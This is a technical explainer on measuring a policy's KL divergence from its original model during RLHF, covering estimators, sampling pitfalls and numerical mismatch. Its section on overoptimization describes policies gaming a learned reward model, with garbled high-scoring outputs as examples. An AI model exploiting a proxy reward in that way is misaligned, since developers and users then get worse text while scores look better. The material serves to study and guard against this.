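# KL Divergence from the Original Model as a Measure of Drift in RLHF

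## RLHF, drift and the KL divergence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. RLHF changes the probabilities so that responses people like become more likely. This makes the model drift from its original version, and the usual measure of that drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the current model from the original. Developers track it because a model that has drifted far can keep earning higher scores in training while its writing gets worse.

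### The three steps of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the standard RLHF recipe, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate good responses written by contractors.

Next the team built a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. For each of 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and training adjusts the network until the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher score. The gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one response to the other. In the notation of *Training a Helpful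 and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the score. A one-point lead therefore gives a probability of 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model being trained is now called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this step. It can therefore run for a long time without more human work, but no person checks the responses as the policy changes.

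The original model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. It is usually the supervised model, but Bai and colleagues did not use demonstrations and instead started from a model they had trained to behave as if it had been given a helpful prompt. "Reference model" is the broader term for whichever frozen model the KL compares the policy with. The reference model is the original model unless a run resets its reference partway.

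### Why the reward model is only a proxy

The reward model's score is the proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the actual quality that developers want. The proxy is fairly accurate on responses like those in its training data. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of labelers who had not supplied training data 69.6% of the time, while the labelers who had supplied it agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

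Reinforcement learning moves the model away from responses like those. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains that a reward model goes wrong because it has limited capacity and is trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. It also reports that when people edited a summary to make it better and shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A bias of that size hardly matters if the reward model only grades a fixed set of summaries, but it matters a good deal once an optimizer makes thousands of updates to raise the score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this as the standard warning about maximizing a learned reward alone.

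Overoptimization is the stage where proxy reward still rises while true reward stalls or falls, and it can produce quite strange text. Stiennon and colleagues print summaries from a policy they deliberately overoptimized. One, of a post by a man who wants to learn gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The summaries of posts about a roommate, a landlord and a broken fridge follow nearly the same template, down to the closing plea for help. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a policy to score well with a classifier of positive product reviews, with nothing to keep it near the original model. Two of its continuations of the same passage from a novel began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

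The term "true reward" also needs care, because labelers' judgments are only a proxy for quality. In the same work, labelers preferred one policy's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, although the policy mostly copied whole sentences from the posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Experimenters can avoid this problem by defining the true reward as the score from a separate "gold" reward model, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) does. They can then compute the true reward at any point in training.

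This weakness is less severe in some kinds of reinforcement learning on language models. In mathematics or programming, a checking program can often replace the reward model, and Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, judges such rewards much less prone to overoptimization. Nobody has a program that checks helpfulness or tone, so training for those qualities still relies on a learned reward model.

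### Why measure drift, and why in outputs

If the reward model is reliable only near the responses it was trained on, developers need to know how far the policy has moved from them. Most of the comparison data used by Ouyang and colleagues came from their supervised models, so distance from the original model roughly indicates how far the policy is from responses that the reward model can score reliably. Moving away from the original model can also weaken existing skills, which the reward does not measure. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their models worse at several public tests of reading comprehension and translation.

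A third use of KL is to record how far a run has moved the model from the original, since neither the number of training steps nor the run's settings show this reliably. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same KL penalty (a term that subtracts a multiple of KL from the reward) but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. Lambert writes that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

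A useful measure of drift has to compare distributions over responses, because the reward model's errors depend on which responses it has to score. The distance between the old and new weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, is less useful because weights matter only through the text they produce. Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, changes many weights but leaves every output the same, while a small change to sensitive weights can change the outputs a lot.

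Some experimental evidence supports using KL divergence to measure drift. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. The size of the weight change, the sparsity of the updates and the rank of the gradients did not consistently track forgetting. KL from the base model did much better. A quadratic curve in KL accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting in a small image-classification network and 71% in language models. These experiments used a success-or-failure reward with no learned reward model, and they averaged KL over the base model's outputs, whereas RLHF averages it over the current policy's outputs.

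The relation also looks looser in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which reports a correlation of only 0.52 between the same kind of KL and forgetting across all its models, methods and datasets. A larger KL did not always go with more forgetting. KL therefore seems to be a better measure of damage than weight distance, but not a precise one.

### The definition and a small example

Write π for the current policy, π₀ for the original model, x for a prompt and y for a response. The KL is

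$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

To estimate the KL divergence for a prompt, developers sample many responses from the current policy. For each response, they take the log of its probability under the current policy and subtract the log of its probability under the original model, then average the results. They use samples because the exact average runs over infinitely many possible responses. Researchers then average over a set of prompts (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*). KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, although the difference in log probabilities for a single response can be negative. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

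The arithmetic is simplest for a single token. Suppose only three tokens can follow "The film was", and training has made the policy more likely to produce a cheerful one.

| Next token | Original | Current | log(current/original) | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.336 | +0.2355 |
| fine | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.405 | −0.0811 |
| dull | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.693 | −0.0693 |

Each contribution is the log-ratio times the *current* probability, and the three add up to 0.085 nats. The KL in the opposite direction, D_KL(original || current), reverses the sign of each log-ratio and weights it by the original probability, which gives 0.092 nats. Because KL is not symmetric, it is not strictly a distance, and a KL figure is ambiguous unless the direction is given.

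### Why RLHF uses D_KL(current || original)

Developers use this direction partly because it is convenient. Estimating the divergence in this direction requires responses sampled from the current policy, which reinforcement learning already generates. The developer runs these responses through the frozen original model and subtracts its log-probabilities from the current policy's.

Another reason to use this direction is that it gives more weight to habits the policy has picked up than to habits it has dropped. Suppose that at some point in a response the original model chose a certain token one time in 10,000, and the current policy chooses it one time in ten. If all the other tokens are treated as a single alternative, the KL is 0.60 nats. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the policy has almost stopped choosing a token the original chose one time in ten, the KL is only 0.10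 nats, about a sixth as much. This weighting mostly suits RLHF, since new habits lead the policy to produce text the reward model has rarely or never scored.

The other direction, D_KL(original || current), averages over responses sampled from the original model and becomes large when the current policy almost never gives responses that the original gave often. Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning minimizes a KL divergence of this form, with the training data in place of the original model.

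PPO involves another KL divergence, which is easy to confuse with the KL from the original model. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out, PPO implicitly penalizes the policy for moving away from a *recent* version of itself. This limits how fast the policy changes, but many small updates can still take it far from where it started, so measuring the total drift requires comparing the policy with the original model.

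### From tokens to whole responses

A KL of 0.085 nats sounds like very little, and figures for whole responses are far larger. The chain rule of probability accounts for the difference. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

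Now average both sides over responses from the current policy. Hold the earlier tokens fixed, and the average of the term at position t over the next token is just the KL between two next-token distributions, the same calculation as in the table. What remains is to average over the openings that the current policy actually writes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

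The KL of a response is therefore the sum of its expected per-token KLs. The end-of-response marker counts as a token, and positions after it add nothing. If every position in a 200-token response shifted as much as the one in the table, the total would be 17 nats.

Even a shift in token probabilities that no reader would notice accumulates over a long response. If the probabilities change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the original model to 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17 in the current policy, the KL divergence is about 0.0055 nats. The same shift at each of 1,000 tokens gives a total of roughly 5.5 nats, which means that the current policy gives its own typical response about 240 times the probability that the original model gave it.

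Published KL figures therefore need to be read alongside response length. Ziegler and colleagues steered their policies to a KL of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, on continuations of 24 tokens. That is 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token, three to five times the shift in the table. Bai and colleagues report that KL typically stayed below 100 nats in their runs, but a 400-token response would reach 100 nats at only 0.25 nats per token. Length can also change during a run. The policies of Stiennon and colleagues learned to write longer summaries, which raises the total KL even if the shift at each token stays the same.

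Researchers often plot the square root of KL, written d, because for small changes KL behaves like the square of a distance. The claim that d grows linearly with the number of training steps is easy to confuse with the claim that reward grows linearly with d, but one can be true without the other. For example, halving the learning rate midway through a run would slow the growth of d per step, but reward plotted against d might still follow the same line.

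## How to measure the KL from the original model

Measuring the KL requires generating text once and scoring it twice. The arithmetic is simple, but the settings at each step matter because several common mistakes give wrong numbers that look plausible.

### The procedure

1. Save a copy of the original model, together with its tokenizer and the template that wraps each prompt, and leave it alone for the rest of the run.
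2. Set aside a few hundred prompts or more that training will never use, and use the same ones at every measurement.
3. Sample responses to those prompts from the current policy, at temperature 1 and with every token allowed. Store the token ids as well as the text.
4. Run each prompt and response through the current policy and through the original model, and record the log-probability that each model gives to each token of the response.
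5. At every token, subtract the original model's log-probability from the current policy's. The difference is the token's log-ratio. Add up the log-ratios over the response, including the marker that ends it.
6. Average the totals over responses, and report the average with its standard error and the mean response length.

Lambert implements this in a few lines of code that generate a response, score it with two forward passes, and subtract one score from the other. Scoring is faster than generation because a model can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel but has to generate them one at a time. KL can also be measured in a run that has no KL penalty. Lambert shows the logs of one such run, with OLMo-2-7B, in which KL rose and then fluctuated over about a million episodes while the reward climbed.

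It is easy to measure the KL from the wrong model, because the reference model in the training code may change during training. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) replaces the frozen reference with a moving average of the policy's weights. The KL from that average can stay level while the policy moves steadily away from the original model. Other recipes keep no reference model, and Lambert gives Kimi K2 and K3 as examples. In either case, the developer has to load the original model separately and measure the KL on saved checkpoints.

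### What each choice changes

The KL is an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts the developer picks. A policy trained to write positive film reviews probably has to change more after a gloomy opening than after a cheerful one, so a test set full of gloomy openings would give a higher KL for the same model. The KL on training prompts measures how far the policy has moved on the prompts it was trained on, while the KL on held-out prompts better estimates how far it has moved on prompts it will receive later. If the set stays fixed, a difference between two checkpoints can't come from a change of prompts, although the average can still hide very large shifts on a few prompts.

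Temperature sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities before sampling. At temperature 1 the sampler uses the model's own probabilities, and at lower temperatures it favors the likely tokens more. In the earlier example of "The film was", the KL is 0.085 nats. If the developer samples at temperature 0.5 but scores at temperature 1, the average log-ratio is 0.26, which isn't a KL because the tokens came from a different distribution than the log-probabilities. Scoring both models at temperature 0.5 as well gives 0.17, which is a KL, but between the sharpened versions of the two models.

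Someone who wants to know what users see might reasonably prefer the KL of the sharpened distribution. For tracking a run, temperature 1 is the better default because it matches the definition and makes runs comparable. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) used different settings for the two purposes. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy at its recommended temperature of 0.6, with the least likely tokens excluded. To compare probabilities, they generated new responses at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded.

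A cap on response length also changes the result. A measurement that stops after 256 tokens gives the KL of the first 256 tokens, which by the chain rule can't exceed the KL of the full response. Two runs are comparable only if they use the same cap, and it should be high enough that most responses end on their own.

The developer can report KL in nats per response or nats per token. The total per response is the KL as defined, and is the number to compare with a budget. The per-token figure is useful when lengths differ, but there are two ways to compute it. Suppose one response has 20 tokens and a total log-ratio of 4 nats, and another has 180 tokens and 9 nats. Dividing all the nats by all the tokens gives 0.065 nats per token, while averaging the two responses' per-token rates (0.2 and 0.05) gives 0.125. A report should state which method it uses.

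### The estimators k1, k2 and k3

An estimator is a rule for turning samples into an estimate. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three of them, which he calls k1, k2 and k3. Write ℓ for the log-ratio of a sample, log π − log π₀, and write r = e^(−ℓ) for the plain ratio π₀/π. The sample can be a token or a whole response. Then

$$k_1 = \ell, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 + \ell.$$

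The procedure above uses k1, which comes straight from the definition of KL. It is unbiased because its expected value is exactly the KL. But ℓ is negative for many samples, though the KL never is, so the average is a small remainder left after large positive and negative values cancel.

Both of the others rely on one fact about r. Averaged over samples from the current policy, r equals 1, because each sample's π₀/π carries a weight of π, and the products add up to the total probability under π₀. For small ℓ,

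$$1 = \mathbb{E}[e^{-\ell}] \approx 1 - \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[\ell^2],$$

so the average of ℓ is close to the average of ℓ²/2. That gives k2. It is never negative and has much less noise, but the approximation drops higher powers of ℓ, so k2 is biased when the log-ratios are large.

To get k3, start with k1 and add r − 1. The average doesn't change, because r − 1 averages to zero, but the noise does. When a sample's ℓ is negative, r − 1 is positive, so the two partly cancel. Since log r is never more than r − 1, k3 can't be negative either. For the film example, the three estimators give these values:

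| Next token | Current probability | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.7 | +0.336 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| fine | 0.2 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| dull | 0.1 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| Average | | 0.085 | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.391 | 0.054 | 0.076 |

The averages of k1 and k3 match the true KL, while the average of k2 is about 6% too low. A single k1 value is typically off by more than four times the true KL.

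Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions, where the exact KL is known, with ten million samples each. The first two rows below are his results. The third is calculated from the formulas for normal distributions and shows what the same test would give at 8 nats, a plausible KL for a whole response. Each standard deviation is for one sample and is given as a multiple of the true KL.

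| True KL | k1 standard deviation | k2 standard deviation | k2 bias | k3 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 1.42 | 0.2% | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.73 | 25% | 1.7 |
| 8 (calculated) | 0.5 | 4.2 | 400% | 373 |

Schulman concluded from the first two rows that k3 looks strictly better than k2, and at those KLs it beats k1 too. At 8 nats the order reverses. There, k2 would average 40 nats instead of 8, and k3 would still average to the correct value over enough samples, but extremely rare samples with an enormous r would make it too noisy to use. For normal distributions, k3 has less noise than k1 only below about 0.63 nats, which is usually well above the KL of a single token but not that of a whole response.

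It makes sense to apply k3 to each token and add up the results, or to apply k1 to the whole response. Both give unbiased estimates of the response's KL. Applying k3 to a whole response's log-ratio is a mistake. Amini and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews. The true KL was 6.76 nats. Whole-response k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, while k1 had a standard deviation of 0.16. The largest errors came from negative reviews that the original model often wrote and the tuned one almost never did.

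*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in models that write a response by filling in masked tokens rather than going left to right. A sequence's log-ratio tends to grow in proportion to its length, and k3 takes the exponential of that log-ratio. The paper uses k2 for its KL penalty instead. This is a sensible choice because of k2's gradient, but it doesn't make k2 a good estimate of how large the KL is.

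### Why one response tells so little

For a four-token response with log-ratios of +0.30, −0.10, +0.05 and +0.25, summing the per-token estimates gives 0.50 with k1, 0.083 with k2 and 0.076 with k3. The k1 estimate is about six times the other two, even though all three are calculated correctly.

The gap arises because k1 depends on the signs of the log-ratios, while k2 and k3 depend mostly on their sizes. Three of the four tokens happened to get a higher probability from the current policy than from the original model, so k1 is high. Another response from the same policy could easily have log-ratios of −0.30, +0.10, −0.05 and −0.25. Its k1 would be −0.50, but its k2 would still be 0.083 and its k3 would be 0.090.

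If the true KL is about 0.08 nats, k1 for a single response has a standard deviation of roughly 0.4, so a value of 0.50 is unremarkable. Averaging over 1,000 responses cancels most of this noise and reduces the standard error to about 0.013, so the average of k1 should be close to the average of k3. Logging both is worthwhile because a difference much larger than their standard errors means something is wrong with the samples or the scoring.

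### Using the full next-token distribution

Some of the noise in k1 is avoidable. It uses only the probability of the token the policy chose, although both models have also computed a probability for every other token in the vocabulary. Amini and colleagues use all of these probabilities to compute the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response, then add up these KLs over the response. In the film example, the position contributes 0.085 whether the policy chose "great" or "dull".

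Statisticians call this Rao–Blackwellization. It replaces a noisy quantity with its average, given everything that came before. The resulting estimate is still unbiased, and it can't be negative because every term is itself a KL. Its variance can't be higher than k1's, but it doesn't fall to zero, because the policy still samples openings at random and some openings lead to larger shifts than others.

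The method lowered the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 nats on the film-review model, with one response for each of 512 prompts. This cut the variance by a little more than half, so about half as many responses would give the same precision. A version of k3 that tunes the weight on r − 1 to the data, instead of fixing it at 1, did no better than k1 in the same test.

Rao–Blackwellization should reduce the variance by a larger factor early in a run, when the two models are nearly identical. In that range, the variance of k1 shrinks in proportion to the KL, while the variance of the Rao–Blackwellized estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the square of the KL. This follows from the mathematics, and the experiment at 6.76 nats doesn't test it.

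The extra arithmetic is minor, because the model already computes a score for every token in the vocabulary each time it predicts one. Memory is a bigger problem. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and four bytes per number, one model's probabilities for a 1,000-token response take up 600 megabytes. Evaluation code can avoid storing them all at once by processing a few positions at a time. For training code, where memory is tighter, Zhang and Ba compute the sum exactly over the most likely tokens and estimate the remainder from a single sampled token. For an occasional check when the KL is several nats, it is simpler to generate more responses and use k1.

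### How many responses to sample

A response's log-ratio is a sum over many tokens, so it is often roughly normal. If it is, its variance is determined by the KL. The ratio r = e^(−ℓ) must average 1, and for a normal ℓ with mean KL and variance v, that average is e^(−KL + v/2). The exponent therefore has to be zero, so v = 2·KL. With n responses, the standard error of k1 is

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{KL}}{n}}.$$

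At a KL of 8 nats, 1,000 responses give a standard error of about 0.13, or less than 2% of the KL. For the film-review experiment, with a KL of 6.76 nats and 512 responses, the rule predicts a standard error of 0.163, and Amini and colleagues measured 0.16.

Small KLs are much harder to measure in relative terms. A standard error of 10% of the KL takes about 200/KL responses, or 25 at 8 nats, 200 at 1 nat and 20,000 at 0.01 nats. In the first few updates of a run, k1 on a modest sample is mostly noise, so per-token k3 or the Rao–Blackwellized estimate is a better choice.

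The standard error of d = √KL, estimated from n responses, is about 1/√(2n) whatever the KL is, so 1,000 responses give a standard error of about 0.02 everywhere on a plot. This stops working near zero, where the estimated KL can be negative and has no real square root.

The formula accounts only for the randomness in sampling responses, but the KL also varies between prompts. Suppose the KL averages 8 nats, with a standard deviation of 4 between prompts, and the aim is to estimate the average for prompts of that kind in general. One response to each of 1,000 prompts then gives a standard error of 0.18, instead of the formula's 0.13. Ten responses to each of 100 prompts require the same amount of generation but give a standard error of 0.42. A new prompt therefore usually reduces the error more than another response to an old one. This matters less when comparing two checkpoints on the same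 prompts, because much of the variation between prompts is common to both.

Real log-ratios can also have heavier tails than a normal distribution, such as when a few responses get stuck repeating a phrase that the original model would be very unlikely to repeat. It is safest to use the formula to plan the sample size, then report the standard error computed from the actual totals, with the totals grouped by prompt. If the variance of the totals is far from twice their mean after allowing for differences between prompts, the developer should read some of the extreme responses.

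### Responses from the wrong distribution

The average log-ratio equals the KL only if the responses come from the policy that the developer is scoring. If they come from some other distribution μ, k1 averages to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_0) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi).$$

This can be too high, too low or negative. In the film example, where the true KL is 0.085 throughout, it works out as follows:

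| Source of the sampled tokens | Average k1 | Average k3 |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Current policy at temperature 0.5 | 0.262 | 0.059 |
| Current policy, always the top token | 0.336 | 0.051 |
| Current policy, least likely 10% removed | 0.172 | 0.060 |
| Older policy, halfway from the original | −0.003 | 0.100 |
| Original model | −0.092 | 0.115 |

The fourth row is an example of top-p sampling, a common setting that removes the least likely tokens and rescales the rest. Some generation software adds to the error by reporting the rescaled probabilities, which here would raise the average k1 to 0.277, more than three times the true KL. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists both top-p sampling and processed log-probabilities among the software faults that developers should fix before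 they try to correct anything in the algorithm.

Samples from an older version of the policy make the KL estimate too low. This happens because PPO often makes several updates on one batch, and some systems generate the next batch with old weights while training continues. If the policy has moved a small distance from the original model along a straight path, samples from an older version that had covered a fraction a of that distance give an estimate of about (2a − 1) times the true KL. The estimate is therefore about 20% too low if the older version had covered 90% of the distance, and roughly zero if it had covered half.

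A negative average k1 is the clearest warning of a mistake, but it has to be compared with its standard error. At a true KL of 0.005 nats, the average k1 of 100 responses is negative about three times in ten by chance. An average several standard errors below zero is very unlikely to be chance, and the likely causes are old samples or swapped models. A developer who logs only k3 will miss this warning, because k3 is never negative, whatever the samples are. The documentation of PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* warns that if the tokens weren't sampled from the model being trained, the function still returns a nonnegative number, but that number doesn't estimate the KL in either direction.

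The simplest fix is to generate new responses from the checkpoint under test. Amini and colleagues give a formula for correcting old samples instead, which weights each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. These weights vary enormously on long responses, so a few responses can dominate the average.

Li and colleagues point out that even when samples come from the right policy, filtering them by reward or holding long ones back for a later batch makes the batch unrepresentative. Training raises the probability of high-reward responses, so removing low-reward ones will tend to overstate the KL. An evaluation on held-out prompts avoids this bias if it keeps every response.

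### When the generator and the trainer disagree

Large training runs usually generate responses with an inference engine such as vLLM and compute updates with a separate trainer. Given the same weights and text, the two programs can return different probabilities because they do the arithmetic in a different order and round differently. Researchers have measured this mismatch closely since 2025.

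The gap between the generator's and the trainer's probabilities is small on average but occasionally huge. Yao, Liu and colleagues found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and the trainer a probability of 0. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the average log-probability gap in each batch was small on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but the largest gaps reached about 1.0, a factor of 2.7 in probability. On a larger model, the most likely next token sometimes differed between the two programs. The generator continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer gave the highest probability to a colon and a new line.

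Qi and colleagues trace most of the mismatch to BF16, the standard 16-bit number format in training. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078, compared with about 1.001 in FP16, an older format with a narrower range. Switching to FP16 brought the two programs' probabilities much closer together. Another approach is to make the programs perform the same operations in the same order. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that the KL between generator and trainer stayed above zero throughout an ordinary BF16 run and was exactly zero once the operations matched.

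Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the KL between the generator and the trainer stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes, in a run that corrected for the mismatch between them. If that figure is per token, it adds up to about 1 nat over a 1,000-token response. A developer who takes the policy's log-probabilities from the generator and the original model's from the trainer would then report a KL of about 1 nat before training had changed the policy.

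To check for numerical error, one can run the whole procedure with the original model as both the policy and the reference. Every log-ratio should then be zero, so any other value is numerical error. Scoring both models in the same program, at the same precision and in the same batches keeps this error small. The batches matter because the same program can give different answers to the same request depending on what else it is processing. Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the output should never vary, and got 80 different completions.

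Scoring both models in the trainer removes most of the error, but some remains because the tokens still come from the generator. The formula for samples from μ applies here too. If the rounding errors are unrelated to what training changed, the remaining bias should be small.

When the generator and trainer assign different probabilities to the same tokens during a run, the cause could be rounding or old weights in the generator. verl's *Rollout Correction*, a guide to an open-source training library, lists differences in precision and software among the causes of mismatch. Li and colleagues separate rounding from old weights by rescoring the tokens in the trainer with the weights the generator used. The gap between that score and the generator's is rounding error, which stayed roughly constant in their runs. Updates made since then cause the gap between that score and the current policy's,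 which grows until the generator receives new weights.

Converting a response to text and back can change its tokens. For example, the tokenizer may join two sampled tokens into one. The developer then scores tokens that the policy never chose. Passing the token ids directly prevents this, which is why the procedure stores them.

### Masks, spikes and longer responses

A batch of responses usually contains padding, meaningless tokens added to make every response as long as the longest. A mask marks which tokens to count. Lambert's short example omits the mask for simplicity, and PyTorch's function leaves it to the user. Without a mask, the sum includes log-ratios for tokens that the policy never sampled. The test with two copies of the original model won't catch this, because identical models assign the same probabilities to padding too. A better check is to score one short response by itself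 and again in a batch with much longer ones. If its total changes by more than rounding error, the mask is wrong. The mask should also exclude the prompt, which the policy didn't write.

A mask that removes all padding can also remove the end-of-text marker, because some tokenizers use the same token for both. Suppose a policy has learned to stop early, and it ends a response at a point where it gives the end marker a probability of 0.4 and the original model gives it 0.02. The log-ratio for that token is 3.0 nats, and the faulty mask leaves it out of the KL estimate. A response cut off by the length cap has no end marker, and the code shouldn't add one.

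Spikes in k3 usually come from a few tokens. If the original model gives a sampled token 1,100 times the probability that the current policy does, the token's log-ratio is −7 and its k3 is about 1,090. In a batch of 1,000 responses, that one token adds more than 1 nat to the average k3, while k1 barely changes. Such a draw should be very rare, since the policy gives the token a probability below 1 in 1,100. Frequent spikes suggest that the tokens came from an older policy or that the two programs compute different probabilities for them. Logging the largest and smallest log-ratios in each batch makes such tokens easy to find, and the Rao–Blackwellized estimate is much less sensitive to them.

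The total KL really does rise when responses get longer, but someone who sees only the totals might conclude that the policy's word choices are drifting faster when it has mostly learned to write more. The per-token KL can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a policy's 200-token answers have a KL of 8 nats, and it then starts adding 200 tokens of boilerplate that contribute 1 nat. The total rises from 8 to 9 nats, while the per-token KL falls from 0.040 to 0.023 nats. Plotting the average log-ratio by position in the response shows whether the policy's word choices have drifted further or its responses have only grown longer.

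### Reading the wrong KL

Training software may log several quantities under the name "KL", including two that don't involve the original model. One is PPO's KL from the policy just before the latest updates. The other compares the generator with the trainer. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) describes verl's version, which averages the generator's log-probability minus the trainer's over the sampled tokens.

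The shape of a KL curve helps to show whether it measures divergence from the original model or from the previous policy. The KL from the original model starts at zero and usually grows over the run, while the KL from the previous policy resets with every batch and tends to stay small. Adding up the per-batch values doesn't give the KL from the original model, because KL behaves more like a squared distance. Two equal steps in the same direction, each with a KL of 0.01, give a combined KL of about 0.04.

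A low KL from the previous policy is weak evidence that a run is healthy. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* reports an experiment in which the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the k1 and k3 estimates of the KL from the previous policy stayed nearly flat and close to their values in a healthy run. Before comparing any logged KL with a budget, the developer should find the line of code that computes it and check which two models it compares, whether it sums or averages over tokens, and which estimator it uses.

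## Why the square root of KL grows in step with training

For small changes, KL behaves like a squared distance. If training keeps pushing a policy in the same direction, KL therefore grows with the square of the number of steps, and its square root, d, grows linearly. The claim that training keeps the same direction is empirical, and the evidence for it is fairly good, though some runs don't fit.

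### KL for a small change in the weights

In the earlier example of "The film was", training moved three token probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for a KL of 0.085 nats. If training had moved each probability only half as far, to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the KL would have been 0.021 nats, about a quarter as much.

The same holds for a whole model. Write θ for the current policy's weights as one long list of numbers, θ₀ for the original model's weights, and δθ for the difference θ − θ₀. A Taylor expansion around the current weights gives the original model's log-probability for a response y:

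$$\log \pi_0(y) \approx \log \pi(y) - \delta\theta^\top g(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta\theta^\top H(y)\,\delta\theta.$$

Here g(y) is the gradient of log π(y), which statisticians call the score. It lists how fast the log-probability of y changes as each weight changes. H(y) is the matrix of second derivatives. Subtracting this expression from log π(y) and averaging over the current policy's responses gives the KL:

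$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \approx \delta\theta^\top\, \mathbb{E}[g] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta\theta^\top\, \mathbb{E}[H]\,\delta\theta.$$

The first-order term vanishes because the average score is zero. The average weights each response's score by π(y), and π(y) times the gradient of log π(y) is the gradient of π(y). Summing over all responses gives the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. The result also follows from the properties of KL, which is never negative and equals zero at δθ = 0, so it has a minimum there and its slope must be zero.

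Differentiating the total probability a second time shows that E[H] equals −E[gg⊤]. The matrix E[gg⊤] is the Fisher information matrix, F, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta\theta^\top F\,\delta\theta.$$

*Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) derives the same formula for the KL in the opposite direction. The two directions differ only in third-order and higher terms, so for small changes it hardly matters which one a developer uses.

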